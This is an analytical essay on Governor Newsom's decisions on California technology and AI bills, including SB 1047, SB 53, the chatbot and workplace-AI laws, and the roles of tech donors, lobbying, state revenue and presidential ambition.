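Newsom's other decisions on technology in those years did not all favour the industry, but in 2023 he vetoed a bill, backed by the Teamsters union, that would have required a human operator in driverless vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The union tried again in 2024, and he vetoed that bill too, the day before he vetoed SB 1047. According to the Los Angeles Times, he said California could protect workers and lead in technology at the same time. The month before, state regulators had released draft rules that could allow companies to test driverless trucks on highways. The Teamsters said this approach would benefit only a few technology billionaires.

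In his message on the second truck bill, Newsom said he had offered several amendments, but the bill's supporters had not accepted them. His office was therefore able to tell legislators what it wanted before a vote, which makes its silence towards Wiener harder to explain as ordinary practice. However, nobody has published the amendments, and a governor can propose changes that he knows the other side will refuse.

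The week before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required web and mobile browsers to let users opt out of data sharing. MarTech's *Newsom vetoes pioneering AI safety legislation* quotes a critic, Justin Kloczko, who was troubled by how much power companies such as Google seemed to have over the governor's office. Google makes the most widely used browser, so it had an obvious interest in the bill, but that does not show it influenced the decision. Newsom signed a narrower successor, AB 566, in October 2025.

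Google also benefited that year when legislators shelved a bill that would have made it and Meta pay news outlets for distributing their work. Under the deal that replaced the bill, Google and the state were expected to spend $250 million over five years on AI research and local journalism, a fraction of what the companies might have owed under the bill. Newsom was a party to the deal and committed public money to it. Newspaper publishers supported it, while journalists' unions opposed it and had no part in the negotiations. Lorena Gonzalez, the head of the state's labour federation, said afterwards that Newsom was "enamored" with tech.

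But Newsom signed SB 976 in 2024 over the industry's objections. It prohibits online services from giving children "addictive" feeds without their parents' consent, or sending them notifications at night and during school hours. Until 2027, a company only has to apply these limits to users it knows are children. After that, it has to apply them to everyone unless it reasonably determines that the user is an adult. The law threatens to reduce the time young people spend on the companies' apps, which earns them money. Opponents included NetChoice, a national trade association, and the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Meta, Google, Amazon, Apple and TikTok's owner.

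Newsom had also signed a children's privacy bill in 2022. When NetChoice sued to block it, he was angry and complained directly to technology executives, according to the Los Angeles Times. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress told the newspaper he did not consider Newsom too close to the industry. As a lobbyist who deals with Newsom, O'Boyle has reason to say this, but Newsom's signing of SB 976 supports the claim.

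### Two chatbot bills in 2025

In September 2025 the Legislature sent Newsom two bills on companion chatbots, AI systems that simulate a lasting human relationship with the user. On 13 October he announced that he had signed SB 243 and vetoed the stricter AB 1064. Families had sued chatbot companies over the suicides of two teenagers, and the California Legislature's official analysis, *AB 1064* (2025), describes both cases.

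SB 243 requires companies to make clear that a chatbot is not a person if users could be misled. Companies must have procedures for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and must report on these procedures to the state's public health department. They must also remind children to take breaks and prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for them.

AB 1064 would have banned companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour. This included encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating, offering therapy without professional supervision, having sexual conversations, and flattering children at the expense of accuracy or their safety.

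Newsom objected that these restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally cause a total ban on children's use of such tools. Opponents led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association gave the example of a teenager who asks a general chatbot how to lose weight and gets tips that are harmless to most people but encourage someone with an eating disorder. The chatbot has no information about the disorder unless the user mentions it. A company could hardly guarantee that its model was incapable of this, so it might exclude everyone under 18.

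AB 1064's wording had a serious problem. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, but under AB 1064 a company could have taken every sensible precaution and still broken the law if its chatbot remained foreseeably capable of harm.

The bill was nevertheless unlikely to lead to a total ban. It defined a companion chatbot as one that remembered the user to personalise the relationship, asked unprompted questions about feelings, and sustained a conversation about personal matters. This could include general systems such as ChatGPT, but because a chatbot had to do all three, a company could have switched off the unprompted questions about feelings for children and kept offering homework help. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, said in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that it would still have allowed educational tools.

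Newsom promised to work with the Legislature on another bill the following year. Axios reported that it was unclear what changes would satisfy him and that his office had not answered its questions. Like Wiener before them, Bauer-Kahan's staff and allies had to guess what Newsom would accept.

The trade associations split over the two bills. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association eventually supported SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064. TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, opposed both. Newsom signed a bill that part of the industry still opposed, but vetoed the one that it feared more. He also rejected the advice of the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had supported AB 1064. Common Sense Media, which sponsored AB 1064, blamed the veto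 on industry pressure in its statement *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

### The "No Robo Bosses Act"

On the same day, Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have prevented employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. According to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025), the bill would also have banned companies from using such systems to punish workers for unionising or to infer their religion.

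Newsom's veto message for SB 7, as quoted by HR Dive, criticises "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". According to *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, employers would have had to disclose almost any automated decision system, including basic scheduling software. Newsom had similarly complained that SB 1047 applied strict standards to even the most basic functions, but the complaint was fairer against SB 7, because its notice duties did extend to routine uses. A state senator had made much the same argument about "low-risk applications" two weeks earlier, in Choi (2025), *Veto Request*.

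SB 7 is still an awkward case for Newsom's stated principles. In 2024 he wanted a law that considered whether AI was making critical decisions, and firing someone is a critical decision. He could have answered that the bill also covered too many trivial decisions.

His other reasons were weaker. He wrote that the bill failed to address incidents of misuse directly, although it would have prohibited several kinds. He also wrote that forthcoming rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency already partly covered some of these uses, but Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) notes that he did not explain to what extent. Newsom had also urged the agency to scale back the rules he was relying on, which it had proposed for automated decisions.

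### The laws of September 2026

Newsom received 1,160 bills in the last months of the 2026 session, and CalMatters reports that he drew special attention to those on AI. On 10 September he signed 13 bills to protect children online. One of them, SB 1119, fulfils the promise he made when he vetoed AB 1064.

SB 1119 limits how long children can talk to chatbots and requires companies to build in mental health resources and write safety plans, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the company must alert the parents and may be liable if it fails to act. SB 1119 is milder than AB 1064 because it lets children use chatbots under supervision, whereas AB 1064 would have barred them from any chatbot capable of harm. But SB 1119 has time limits and parental alerts that AB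 1064 lacked, and it is stronger than SB 243. OpenAI supported SB 1119.

AB 1709, which he signed the same day, is harder to reconcile with his veto of AB 1064. It requires social media companies to either stop offering features such as infinite scroll to users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged him to veto it, arguing that it defined addictive features so broadly that it would effectively ban children under 16 from social media. Eleven months earlier, Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 over a similar fear that it could keep children from using chatbots. He may think that children need to learn to use AI but do not need social media, which would make the two decisions consistent. Otherwise, he had become more willing to accept broad restrictions.

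On 30 September he signed several laws on AI at work, including SB 947, the successor to SB 7. It keeps SB 7's central prohibition but requires much less notice, and a company that only uses scheduling software does not have to give any. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report, says that an employer relying "primarily" on AI to fire or discipline someone must have a person check the decision against other evidence, such as managers' evaluations. The employer must then tell the worker in writing that it used AI, describe the data, and name someone who can explain the decision.

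SB 951 requires employers to say in their legally required mass layoff notices whether AI is a substantial cause. Two other laws ban surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms and AI that infers workers' emotions. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Gonzalez, who had complained two years earlier about Newsom's fondness for technology, declared victory in a statement from the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026).

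Annette Bernhardt, who studies technology and work at Berkeley, called these laws a breakthrough but said there was much more to do on electronic monitoring and management by algorithm (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*).

Newsom also signed AB 1864 that day. His office's announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), says that companies making synthetic genes will have to verify their customers and check what genetic material they send out. Someone who designs a virus with a small biology model still has to get the genes made, so AB 1864 offers some protection against the danger Newsom had accused SB 1047 of ignoring, without regulating any AI model.

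In three cases, Newsom vetoed an AI bill and later signed another on the same subject.

| Vetoed | His main objection | Signed later | Did the later bill meet the objection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | It selected models by size | SB 53 (2025) | No, it still uses a computation threshold |
| SB 7 (2025) | Employers would have to give notice of innocuous tools | SB 947 (2026) | Yes, notice is due only after AI was the main basis for discipline or dismissal |
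| AB 1064 (2025) | It could keep children from using chatbots at all | SB 1119 (2026) | Yes, children may use chatbots within limits |

Newsom's veto messages on SB 7 and AB 1064 were thus good guides to what he would sign next, unlike his message on SB 1047. This weakens the idea that his written objections are never his real reasons, and it makes the gap between SB 53 and his letter on SB 1047 more surprising.

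### Three rules tested against the record

Newsom's remarks at Dreamforce suggest that he signs bills about specific harms that people have already suffered. Most of the 2024 laws fit this rule, especially those on deepfakes and sexual images. So do his vetoes of SB 1047 and of the truck bills, which dealt with vehicles not yet in ordinary use. But he vetoed AB 1064, which responded to the deaths of teenagers, and he signed SB 896, SB 53 and AB 1864, which deal mainly with disasters that have not happened. He seems to avoid placing heavy duties on AI companies to prevent such disasters, which is a narrower preference than the one he described.

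His critics would expect him to veto the bills the industry opposes most. That fits his vetoes of SB 1047, AB 1064 and the browser bill. It does not fit SB 976 or the 2022 children's privacy law, which he signed, and it fits SB 53 poorly, since OpenAI and Meta were still objecting to it the week before he signed it. Critics could reply that the companies opposed these bills less fiercely than the ones he vetoed, but then their rule cannot be refuted unless opposition is measured independently of whether he signed the bill.

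Newsom signed SB 947, which met his stated objections to SB 7, even though business still opposed it. This is some evidence that he vetoed SB 7 because of those objections rather than to serve business. The evidence is imperfect because the Chamber of Commerce represents employers in general, and the law costs companies that use AI more than those that develop it. He also signed it in 2026, when he may have had new political reasons to side with workers.

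SB 53, SB 947 and AB 566 fit well with a pattern in which Newsom vetoes a strict bill and later signs a narrower version, and SB 1119 partly fits. The truck bill does not fit, since he vetoed it in two successive years. Most of the bills he signed, including SB 976 and SB 243, do not fit either, because he had not vetoed an earlier version. On addictive feeds he moved in the opposite direction, from SB 976 to the stricter AB 1709.

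Even where the bills fit this pattern, it is weak evidence of tactics, because a governor whose views never changed could have made the same decisions without planning ahead. His promise to develop a new chatbot bill is better evidence of planning, but he made it after the Legislature had passed AB 1064, and it also served to soften disappointment over his veto.

### Bills that never reached him

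All three rules are tested only on bills that both houses passed, which are not a fair sample of what legislators wanted. Suppose legislators introduce ten bills that technology companies oppose. Seven die in committee, one is weakened by its author until the companies stop objecting, and two reach the governor unchanged. He signs the weakened bill and one of the unchanged ones. He has signed two of the three bills that reached him and looks quite willing to regulate the industry, but only one of the ten became law as its author wanted.

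These numbers are invented, but Newsom's record contains examples of each kind. He never had to sign or veto the bill on payments for news, because legislators shelved it in favor of a deal he had joined. Before SB 243 reached him, amendments exempted video games and smart speakers and delayed some requirements. Common Sense Media and another group withdrew their support because they thought the bill too weak, and Lima-Strong reports that Newsom's office had been consulted on the latest changes. His signature therefore partly shows that he approved of a bill his own staff had helped shape. Even AB 1064 was milder than its author had planned, because the Senate had removed several provisions opponents disliked.

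As the veto model predicts, legislators also tailor their bills to what they expect a governor to sign. The more accurately they predict his decisions, the fewer bills he vetoes, and the less his signatures show about which bills he would have refused.

Comparing SB 243 with AB 1064 avoids some of these problems. The bills dealt with the same harm and passed in the same month, and each author supported the other's bill, so neither a change in politics nor a rivalry between sponsors can explain why Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. But AB 1064 was both stricter and more feared by the industry, so he could have made that choice because he disliked broad restrictions or because he wanted to please technology companies.

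## Tech donors, lobbyists and presidential ambitions

Newsom's critics often say he decides AI bills with technology donors and a presidential campaign in mind. Unlike most other possible influences on him, donations are publicly recorded, so readers can at least check who gave, how much and when.

### Gifts to defeat the recall

In September 2021, Californians voted on whether to remove Newsom from office before the end of his first term, and he won easily. A donor could give his re-election committee at most $32,400, according to Bloomberg Government's *Wealthy Donors Fuel Newsom’s $13 Million California Recall Fight*, but the committee fighting the recall accepted gifts in the millions. In the table, the figure for Reed Hastings comes from the state's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), the one for Ron Conway from the Los Angeles Times' *These tech investors are spending big on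 either side of California recall* (2021), and the rest from KQED's *Newsom Staved Off the Recall*.

| Donor | Known for | Given against the recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | $3,000,000 |
| Priscilla Chan | Runs a charity with her husband, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | $750,000 |
| DoorDash executives and their spouses | Food delivery | $500,000 |
| Laurene Powell Jobs | Widow of Apple's founder | $400,000 |
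| Ron Conway | Early investor in Google, PayPal and Airbnb | $200,000 |
| Eric Schmidt | Former chief executive of Google | $100,000 |

The Los Angeles Times also lists Marissa Mayer, formerly of Yahoo, Jeffrey Lawson, formerly of Twilio, and Schmidt among those who gave more than $100,000. Schmidt separately gave the maximum to Newsom's re-election committee.

These gifts were large but made up a small part of the total. KQED counted at least $3.8 million from technology donors, not including Hastings. The campaign against the recall raised $54 million in its first five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big donors helping Newsom fight California recall* (2021). Technology donors therefore supplied roughly 7% of that sum, or 13% with Hastings. Unions gave far more. In July 2021 CalMatters found that they had supplied about 45% of the $39 million in the main committee, or more than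 $17 million, while businesses of all kinds had supplied 36%.

If contributions had determined Newsom's decisions, the unions should have done better. He twice vetoed the Teamsters' bill on driverless trucks, and in 2025 he vetoed SB 7, the bill on automated firing. The comparison is rough, because unions want many things from a governor and may have cared more about pay and pensions than about AI. Technology donors also have other interests. Hastings, for example, is a major supporter of charter schools, which gave him a reason to want a friendly governor regardless of AI policy.

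The donors also gave this money more than a year before ChatGPT appeared and three years before the veto, so they can't have had SB 1047 in mind. Some tech donors had opposed Newsom. In 2018 Hastings gave $7 million to a committee backing one of Newsom's Democratic rivals, CalMatters reported. David Sacks, the investor whose attitude to AI Newsom criticised in 2025, gave Newsom nearly $60,000 in 2018 but spent more than $100,000 trying to remove him in 2021.

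Conway is the donor with the clearest connection to SB 1047. He gave money, gathered 75 industry figures to denounce the recall, and opposed the bill in 2024. Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (White and Korte, 2024) describes him as a fixture of San Francisco politics who has supported both Newsom and Wiener. Conway's support did not stop Wiener from writing the bill, so it is hard to argue that it was enough to make Newsom veto it. But if Newsom was planning a national campaign, he had more to gain from Conway than Wiener did.

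### Lobbying and the business coalition's letter

Meta and Google spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying the Legislature, the governor's office and state agencies in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times. The money also went toward dozens of other policies, and the newspaper's total is not broken down by policy, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much was spent on SB 1047. The figure also excludes the three months before the veto, including the weeks when the bill was on Newsom's desk.

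Who did the lobbying may have mattered more than the amount. White and Korte report that the bill's opponents hired prominent lobbying firms, some of whose principals have ties to Newsom, but give no names. *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a Transformer opinion piece attacking the veto, says that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, whom it calls a Newsom confidant. Capitol Weekly ranks Kinney among the 100 most influential people in the state capital and describes him as a co-founder of the firm Axiom Advisors, but its profile is not evidence that Andreessen Horowitz hired him. The claim therefore depends on a hostile commentator and still needs a lobbying filing to confirm it. Even a confirmed hire would show only that Andreessen Horowitz paid for access, not what Kinney told the governor or whether it made a difference.

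The best evidence of what businesses asked for is a letter of 6 September 2024. In it, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other groups, including TechNet and the National Venture Capital Association, asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. They quoted his warning from the May summit about chasing "a shiny object" and called SB 1047 "precisely that bill".

Several of their arguments reappeared in his veto message three weeks later. They wrote that the bill equated a model's size with its risk, which made it both "overly broad and too narrow", since cheaper and more efficient models could still cause critical harm. They objected to regulating the development of a technology instead of its uses. They also suggested an executive order or another bill the following year instead, similar to what Newsom announced on the day of the veto.

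The resemblance does not prove that Newsom copied the letter, because Fei-Fei Li had criticised size-based rules in front of him in May and the argument was common by September. He left out other complaints from the letter, several of which were about provisions that Wiener later removed.

| Complaint in the letter | Did Newsom make it in his veto message? | What happened in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
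| Uses computation and cost to decide which models are dangerous | Yes | Still uses computation, but not cost |
| Regulates the technology instead of its uses | Yes | Still regulates developers |
| Makes developers liable for what others do with their models | No | Dropped |
| Requires a way to shut models down | No | Dropped |
| Requires computing companies to identify their customers | No | Dropped |
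| Acts before the federal government | No, he defended state action | Still acts first, but lets federal rules stand in for the state's on incident reports |

In September 2024, the coalition's letter was a better guide to what SB 53 would contain than Newsom's veto message. SB 53 kept the two features that Newsom had criticised and dropped three that only the coalition had attacked. But it also dropped the yearly audits, which the coalition had not mentioned in its letter.

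This is some of the strongest evidence that the industry influenced the outcome, but it doesn't show how. Newsom's office may have passed the complaints on to Wiener and made addressing them a condition of signing. Wiener may instead have made the concessions to the companies directly, or to legislators who listened to them, after seeing how much opposition the first bill attracted. In either case, the veto helped the industry because it forced the bill's supporters to start again and look for a version that fewer people would oppose.

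The industry can also try to stop a bill before it reaches the governor. On 12 September 2025, a day before the Legislature finished with SB 53, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan held back a bill on discrimination by automated systems. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributes this partly to the industry's concerns. SB 1047 was unusual because its opponents lost in both houses, which left Newsom as their last chance. According to White and Korte, they put more of their hopes in him with every vote they lost.

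### Friends and thanks

Newsom's ties to the industry are also personal. Benioff, who interviewed him at Dreamforce, is a close friend. The guests at Newsom's 2008 wedding included Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin and Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, the Los Angeles Times reported. In August 2024, as SB 1047 approached its final votes, Newsom and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, signed an agreement on training students, teachers and workers, according to Governor Newsom's office (2025).

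Friendships like these give a few executives a hearing that most citizens never get. But none of the accounts cited here of the campaign against SB 1047 lists Benioff or Salesforce as an opponent, so Newsom's closest known friendship in the industry is weak evidence about why he vetoed the bill. Newsom has also fallen out with executives over policy, as when an industry association sued to block the children's privacy law he had signed.

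Newsom's background could have had the same effect without any lobbying, because he may already have shared the industry's outlook. Dee Dee Myers, who runs his office for business and economic development, told the Los Angeles Times that he grew up around technology and among people who believed "you could make these things work". A decision that pleases technology companies therefore need not be a favour to them, although the people he spends time with also influence his sympathy for the industry.

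Several prominent investors thanked Newsom after the veto. Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor, praised his "leadership", and Conway promised to work with him on a regulatory framework. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, thanked him for choosing "California Dynamism, economic growth, and freedom to compute" over "doomerism", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*. Their thanks show little more than that they welcomed the veto. By December, Fortune (2024) was calling Andreessen Horowitz's campaign a "winning crusade". Martin Casado, the partner who had led much of it, said that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias and should not be driving the discussion.

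Hoffman and Conway give to Democrats, whereas Transformer describes Andreessen Horowitz as leaning to the far right. If Newsom was trying to please donors to a future presidential campaign, Hoffman's and Conway's opinions should have counted for more than those of the firm that campaigned hardest.

Newsom's defenders reply that rich and famous people stood on both sides. Fortune reported that more than a hundred Hollywood figures, including the television producer Shonda Rhimes and the actor Mark Hamill, backed SB 1047 in the week before the veto. Anthropic worked with Wiener on amendments. Elon Musk endorsed the bill, and a supporter recounting the campaign in Astral Codex Ten was more excited about his endorsement than any other.

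Hollywood is a better example than Musk, because it has long financed Democrats and Newsom disappointed people there whose support he would want in a national campaign. By 2024 Musk had moved to the right, threatened to take his companies out of California and quarrelled with Newsom in public, so Newsom could not expect a donation from him whatever he did. The bill's opponents also included organisations with little to offer Newsom. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Roll Call that the bill would probably have shut out academics and non-profits that build on open-source models. Eight House Democrats from California also wanted a veto.

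Newsom's spokesman, Bob Salladay, said at the time that the governor "rejects the friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry" and pointed to the other AI bills he had signed that month. Newsom had also signed SB 976, a bill on addictive feeds that the industry opposed, which partly supports Salladay's point. But Newsom may still give the industry more weight when a bill threatens its most valuable new product.

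### The state budget's dependence on technology shares

Newsom also had a reason to listen to the industry because of the state budget. Personal income tax is California's largest source of revenue, and technology companies pay many employees partly in shares, as CalMatters explains. When employees gain full ownership of the shares, the state taxes their value as income. Suppose an engineer receives 1,000 shares and pays 10% tax on them. If the shares are worth $100 each, the state collects $10,000. If enthusiasm for AI has pushed the price to $300, it collects $30,000. The state loses the extra $20,000 if the price falls back.

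The top 1% of earners, about 175,000 taxpayers, pay around half of California's income tax, according to *Spending Watch*, published by the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, has estimated that stock pay at major technology companies accounted for about 10% of all income tax withheld from pay in 2025, up from 6% three years earlier. The figures appear in *California's AI Revenue Trap* (2026), a blog post hostile to the state's policies.

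In January 2026, Newsom credited AI with a projected windfall of $42 billion over three years, Capitol Weekly reported. He expected a $2.9 billion deficit in a $349 billion budget, while the Legislative Analyst's Office expected an $18 billion deficit. By May, revenue was $16.5 billion above projections, including $13.6 billion in personal income tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Cash Buoys Newsom Budget as He Pitches New Software Tax* (2026). That month, the analysts warned that the windfall was hiding a persistent gap between spending and revenue, according to Webster's *California's AI revenue windfall masks structural deficits* (2026).

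*Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026) reports November 2026 estimates of what would happen to California's budget if the AI boom ended. If share prices slowed down in 2027, the state would be short $15 billion a year by 2028–29. Closing that gap with cuts would mean reversing essentially every expansion of services since 2019–20, including health coverage for undocumented adults. An abrupt crash would raise the shortfall to $35 billion a year.

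Newsom's allies and opponents both pointed to this dependence in 2024. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told White and Korte that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill opposed by the industry that drives the biggest swings in income tax, and that he is "actually quite risk-averse". Todd O'Boyle, the lobbyist for the Chamber of Progress, said Newsom knew the state needed a healthy technology sector to pay for its social safety net. The business coalition made this argument to Newsom directly, reminding him that it was an "incredibly challenging budget year".

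Protecting the money for schools and health care is part of a governor's job, so vetoing a bill for that reason is more respectable than doing so to please donors, even if he has misjudged the risk. One might expect Newsom to have mentioned this motive, but in his veto message he does so only indirectly, by noting how many of the leading AI companies are in California.

The coalition put the risk to future tax revenue at only "tens of millions of dollars". Even $99 million would be less than 0.03% of the 2026 budget. It also warned, more vaguely, that the bill would drive investment elsewhere, with far-reaching effects on revenue. A cautious governor might have worried about this even if he thought it unlikely, since a 1% chance of losing $10 billion a year is as bad on average as a certain loss of $100 million a year. But there is no good evidence that SB 1047 would have moved share prices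 or driven out enough rich taxpayers to cause a loss that large.

The timing also counts against revenue as the main explanation. State revenue depended more on technology shares in 2025 than in 2022, and Newsom's last budget, in 2026, relied heavily on them. If he had been deciding mainly on revenue, he should have become more reluctant to regulate AI, but he signed SB 53 in 2025 and stricter laws on chatbots and automated firing in 2026. SB 53's duties were light enough that he could sign it without much fear for the budget. The later laws are harder to reconcile with a concern for revenue, although he knew by then that another governor would face any shortfall after January 2027.

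Newsom's position on taxing the rich fits the revenue motive better. Cooper (2026) reported for the Associated Press that in June 2026 he called for a national "billionaires' tax" while fighting a proposal for a similar tax in California. A governor worried about state revenue could hold both positions, because a billionaire can escape a state tax by moving to Nevada but can't escape a federal tax that way. Someone who mainly wanted to please billionaires would have opposed both taxes. However, Newsom had no power to enact a national tax, so all he could lose by supporting one was the goodwill of the people who would have to pay it.

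Walters (2026) describes the same tension in *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics*, a CalMatters column of 1 December. He writes that the state's politicians are trying to get tougher on AI while depending on income from AI shares to support the budget and perhaps a presidential campaign. For Newsom, the budget and a campaign are linked because rivals could use a collapse in state revenue against him. Darry Sragow, a Democratic strategist, said early in 2026 that an AI crash "would be very difficult to navigate through", according to HSJ Chronicle's *The ‘nightmare’ budget scenario looming over California*.

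### Presidential ambition in 2024

Some observers immediately linked the veto to a possible presidential run. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, told White and Korte that most elected officials would struggle against opposition on this scale, particularly those who wanted to keep open the option of running for president. For someone considering a run in the next four to eight years, she said, angering technology donors was "a scary thing". She was describing an incentive and did not claim to know what Newsom had thought. Transformer went further and concluded that he had "evidently" decided that alienating powerful donors would do him too much harm.

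The main difficulty with this explanation is that national opinion favored signing the bill. The same article argues that Newsom may have miscalculated, because voters overwhelmingly wanted AI regulation and said they would hold him responsible for a future AI disaster. A September 2024 YouGov poll found that nearly 80% of voters nationally supported SB 1047, Fortune reported.

The explanation could still hold if donors pay closer attention than voters. An investor who has spent months fighting a bill will remember what the governor did with it, while a voter who supports the bill when a pollster describes it may never think about it again. This is a standard reason why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups with little at stake, and it probably applied to AI in 2024. So the number of people who support a bill is a poor guide to a candidate's interests unless one knows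 how strongly they feel.

Newsom's presidential prospects were also uncertain. Kamala Harris was the Democratic candidate in September 2024, and if she had won, she would probably have run again in 2028, leaving him to wait until 2032. Voters and donors would have had eight years to forget SB 1047. A distant and uncertain campaign was a weaker reason for a veto than the certain displeasure of the state's largest industry, which he had to work with for two more years.

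### How the incentive changed

Donald Trump's victory left the 2028 Democratic nomination open and gave Newsom an opponent to attack in the meantime. By mid-2025, a Democratic governor could present almost any state AI law as resistance to Trump, who wanted to stop states from passing such laws. Newsom did so in June and again around the signing of SB 53. In December, he said in his office's *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) that Trump's order on state AI laws advanced "corruption, not innovation". His office added that leaving AI to the federal government alone would mean no safeguards at all.

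In February 2026, union leaders from Nevada and other states that vote early in the Democratic primaries said Newsom would have to be tougher on the technology industry if he wanted their support in 2028, according to Bloomberg Law's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026). They also drew attention to his close relationships in Silicon Valley. Stewart had treated those relationships as something a candidate must protect, but they had become a liability with the unions, whose support Newsom also needed.

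Newsom's tone changed gradually. In March he told Axios (2026) that he was "not a 'doomer'" but believed in guardrails, and that politicians had failed to steer the debate on social media. By May he was warning that resentment of AI and of billionaires would dominate the 2026 and 2028 elections, and that "the pitchforks are here" (Russell, *Newsom says AI resentment to dominate future elections. 'The pitchforks are here'*). In *Newsom Is Trying to Have It Both Ways on AI*, Bloomberg columnist Smith (2026) noted that Newsom's usual boasts about California "writing the rules of the future" had become awkward now that the state's AI companies were upending people's livelihoods.

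His next proposals went well beyond regulating AI models. Along with the national billionaires' tax, he suggested in June that the federal government own a stake in AI companies. In July he spoke of the need to "democratize our economy" as AI eliminated jobs. *Newsom’s populist act* (Kuang, 2026) describes him as choosing AI-driven inequality, a popular issue, to define his expected campaign. In September he signed most of what the unions had asked for on AI at work, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026).

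Polls explain why. The NBC News article *Gavin Newsom takes a populist turn on AI* cites a May 2026 poll by YouGov and The Economist in which 71% of Americans, including large majorities of both parties, said AI development was moving too fast. In the congressional elections that November, 56% of voters in an NBC poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice, Walters reports. Democrats spent more than $100 million on advertisements that accused Republicans of being too accommodating to AI companies.

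Two weeks after those elections, Newsom said that AI regulation should be "table stakes" for any serious presidential candidate in 2028 (Datoc, 2026, *Newsom says AI regulation should be 'table stakes' for any 2028 candidate*). He still said he had not decided whether to run. The same day, he published a plan for state powers over AI and presented it as a national model. Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as 'Template' for Washington* (2026), connected the plan to his preparations for "a likely presidential run".

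Most of this evidence dates from after Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The unions' threat came four months later and the polls at least seven months later. They may help explain his conduct in 2026, but an explanation of why he signed the bill has to rely on what he could see at the time, chiefly the advantage of opposing Trump and the public's existing unease about AI. He may have expected public alarm to grow, but that explanation depends on his foresight as well as his ambition.

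### Making ambition testable

Observers have cited Newsom's ambition to explain both his veto of SB 1047 and his later support for regulation. Both explanations could be right, since the best policy for a candidate can change in a year. But ambition is a weak explanation if it can fit any decision after the fact. Testing it requires saying in advance whose support he wants and what those people want him to do.

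The table compares two versions on three decisions. The predictions assume that he cares only about the group named.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | National billionaires' tax (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **He wants money from technology donors** | Veto | Sign only if their objections are mild | Oppose |
| **He wants support from voters nationally** | Sign | Sign | Support |
| **What he did** | Vetoed | Signed | Supported |

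Neither version explains all three decisions, since the donor version fails on the tax and the voter version fails on SB 1047. A combined version works if Newsom gave more weight to donors in 2024 and more to voters in 2026, which is plausible because voters cared much more about AI by 2026. But anyone can make two opposite motives fit the record by shifting their weights at the right moment, so the combined version needs support from decisions it was not designed to explain.

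The best test would be a bill that reached Newsom twice in the same form, once before public opinion changed and once after. The driverless truck bill reached him twice almost unchanged, but in 2023 and 2024, both before the change. The timing is better for SB 7 and its successor, SB 947, because the unions issued their threat after he vetoed the first in October 2025 and before he signed the second in September 2026. But SB 947 also removed the notice requirements he had complained about, so he might have signed it without any threat.

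If ambition drives these decisions, other likely presidential candidates should have become stricter as the public grew worried, while governors with no such plans should have changed less. Several likely candidates did change their positions in 2026. JB Pritzker of Illinois proposed a two-year pause on tax incentives for data centers, and in September he promoted a bill that would require outside reports on whether AI developers follow their own safety frameworks. Harris called for slowing down advanced AI development that same week, according to *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026). Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania offered data centers faster permits if they paid for their power and protected workers.

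The comparison is still weak because politicians with no known presidential plans moved in the same direction. Massachusetts senators drafted a bill that goes further than Illinois's, with independent evaluations of AI models every four months. Public concern or advances in the technology can evidently lead to strict bills without a presidential campaign. A fair test would rank governors by presidential ambition before looking at what they had signed.

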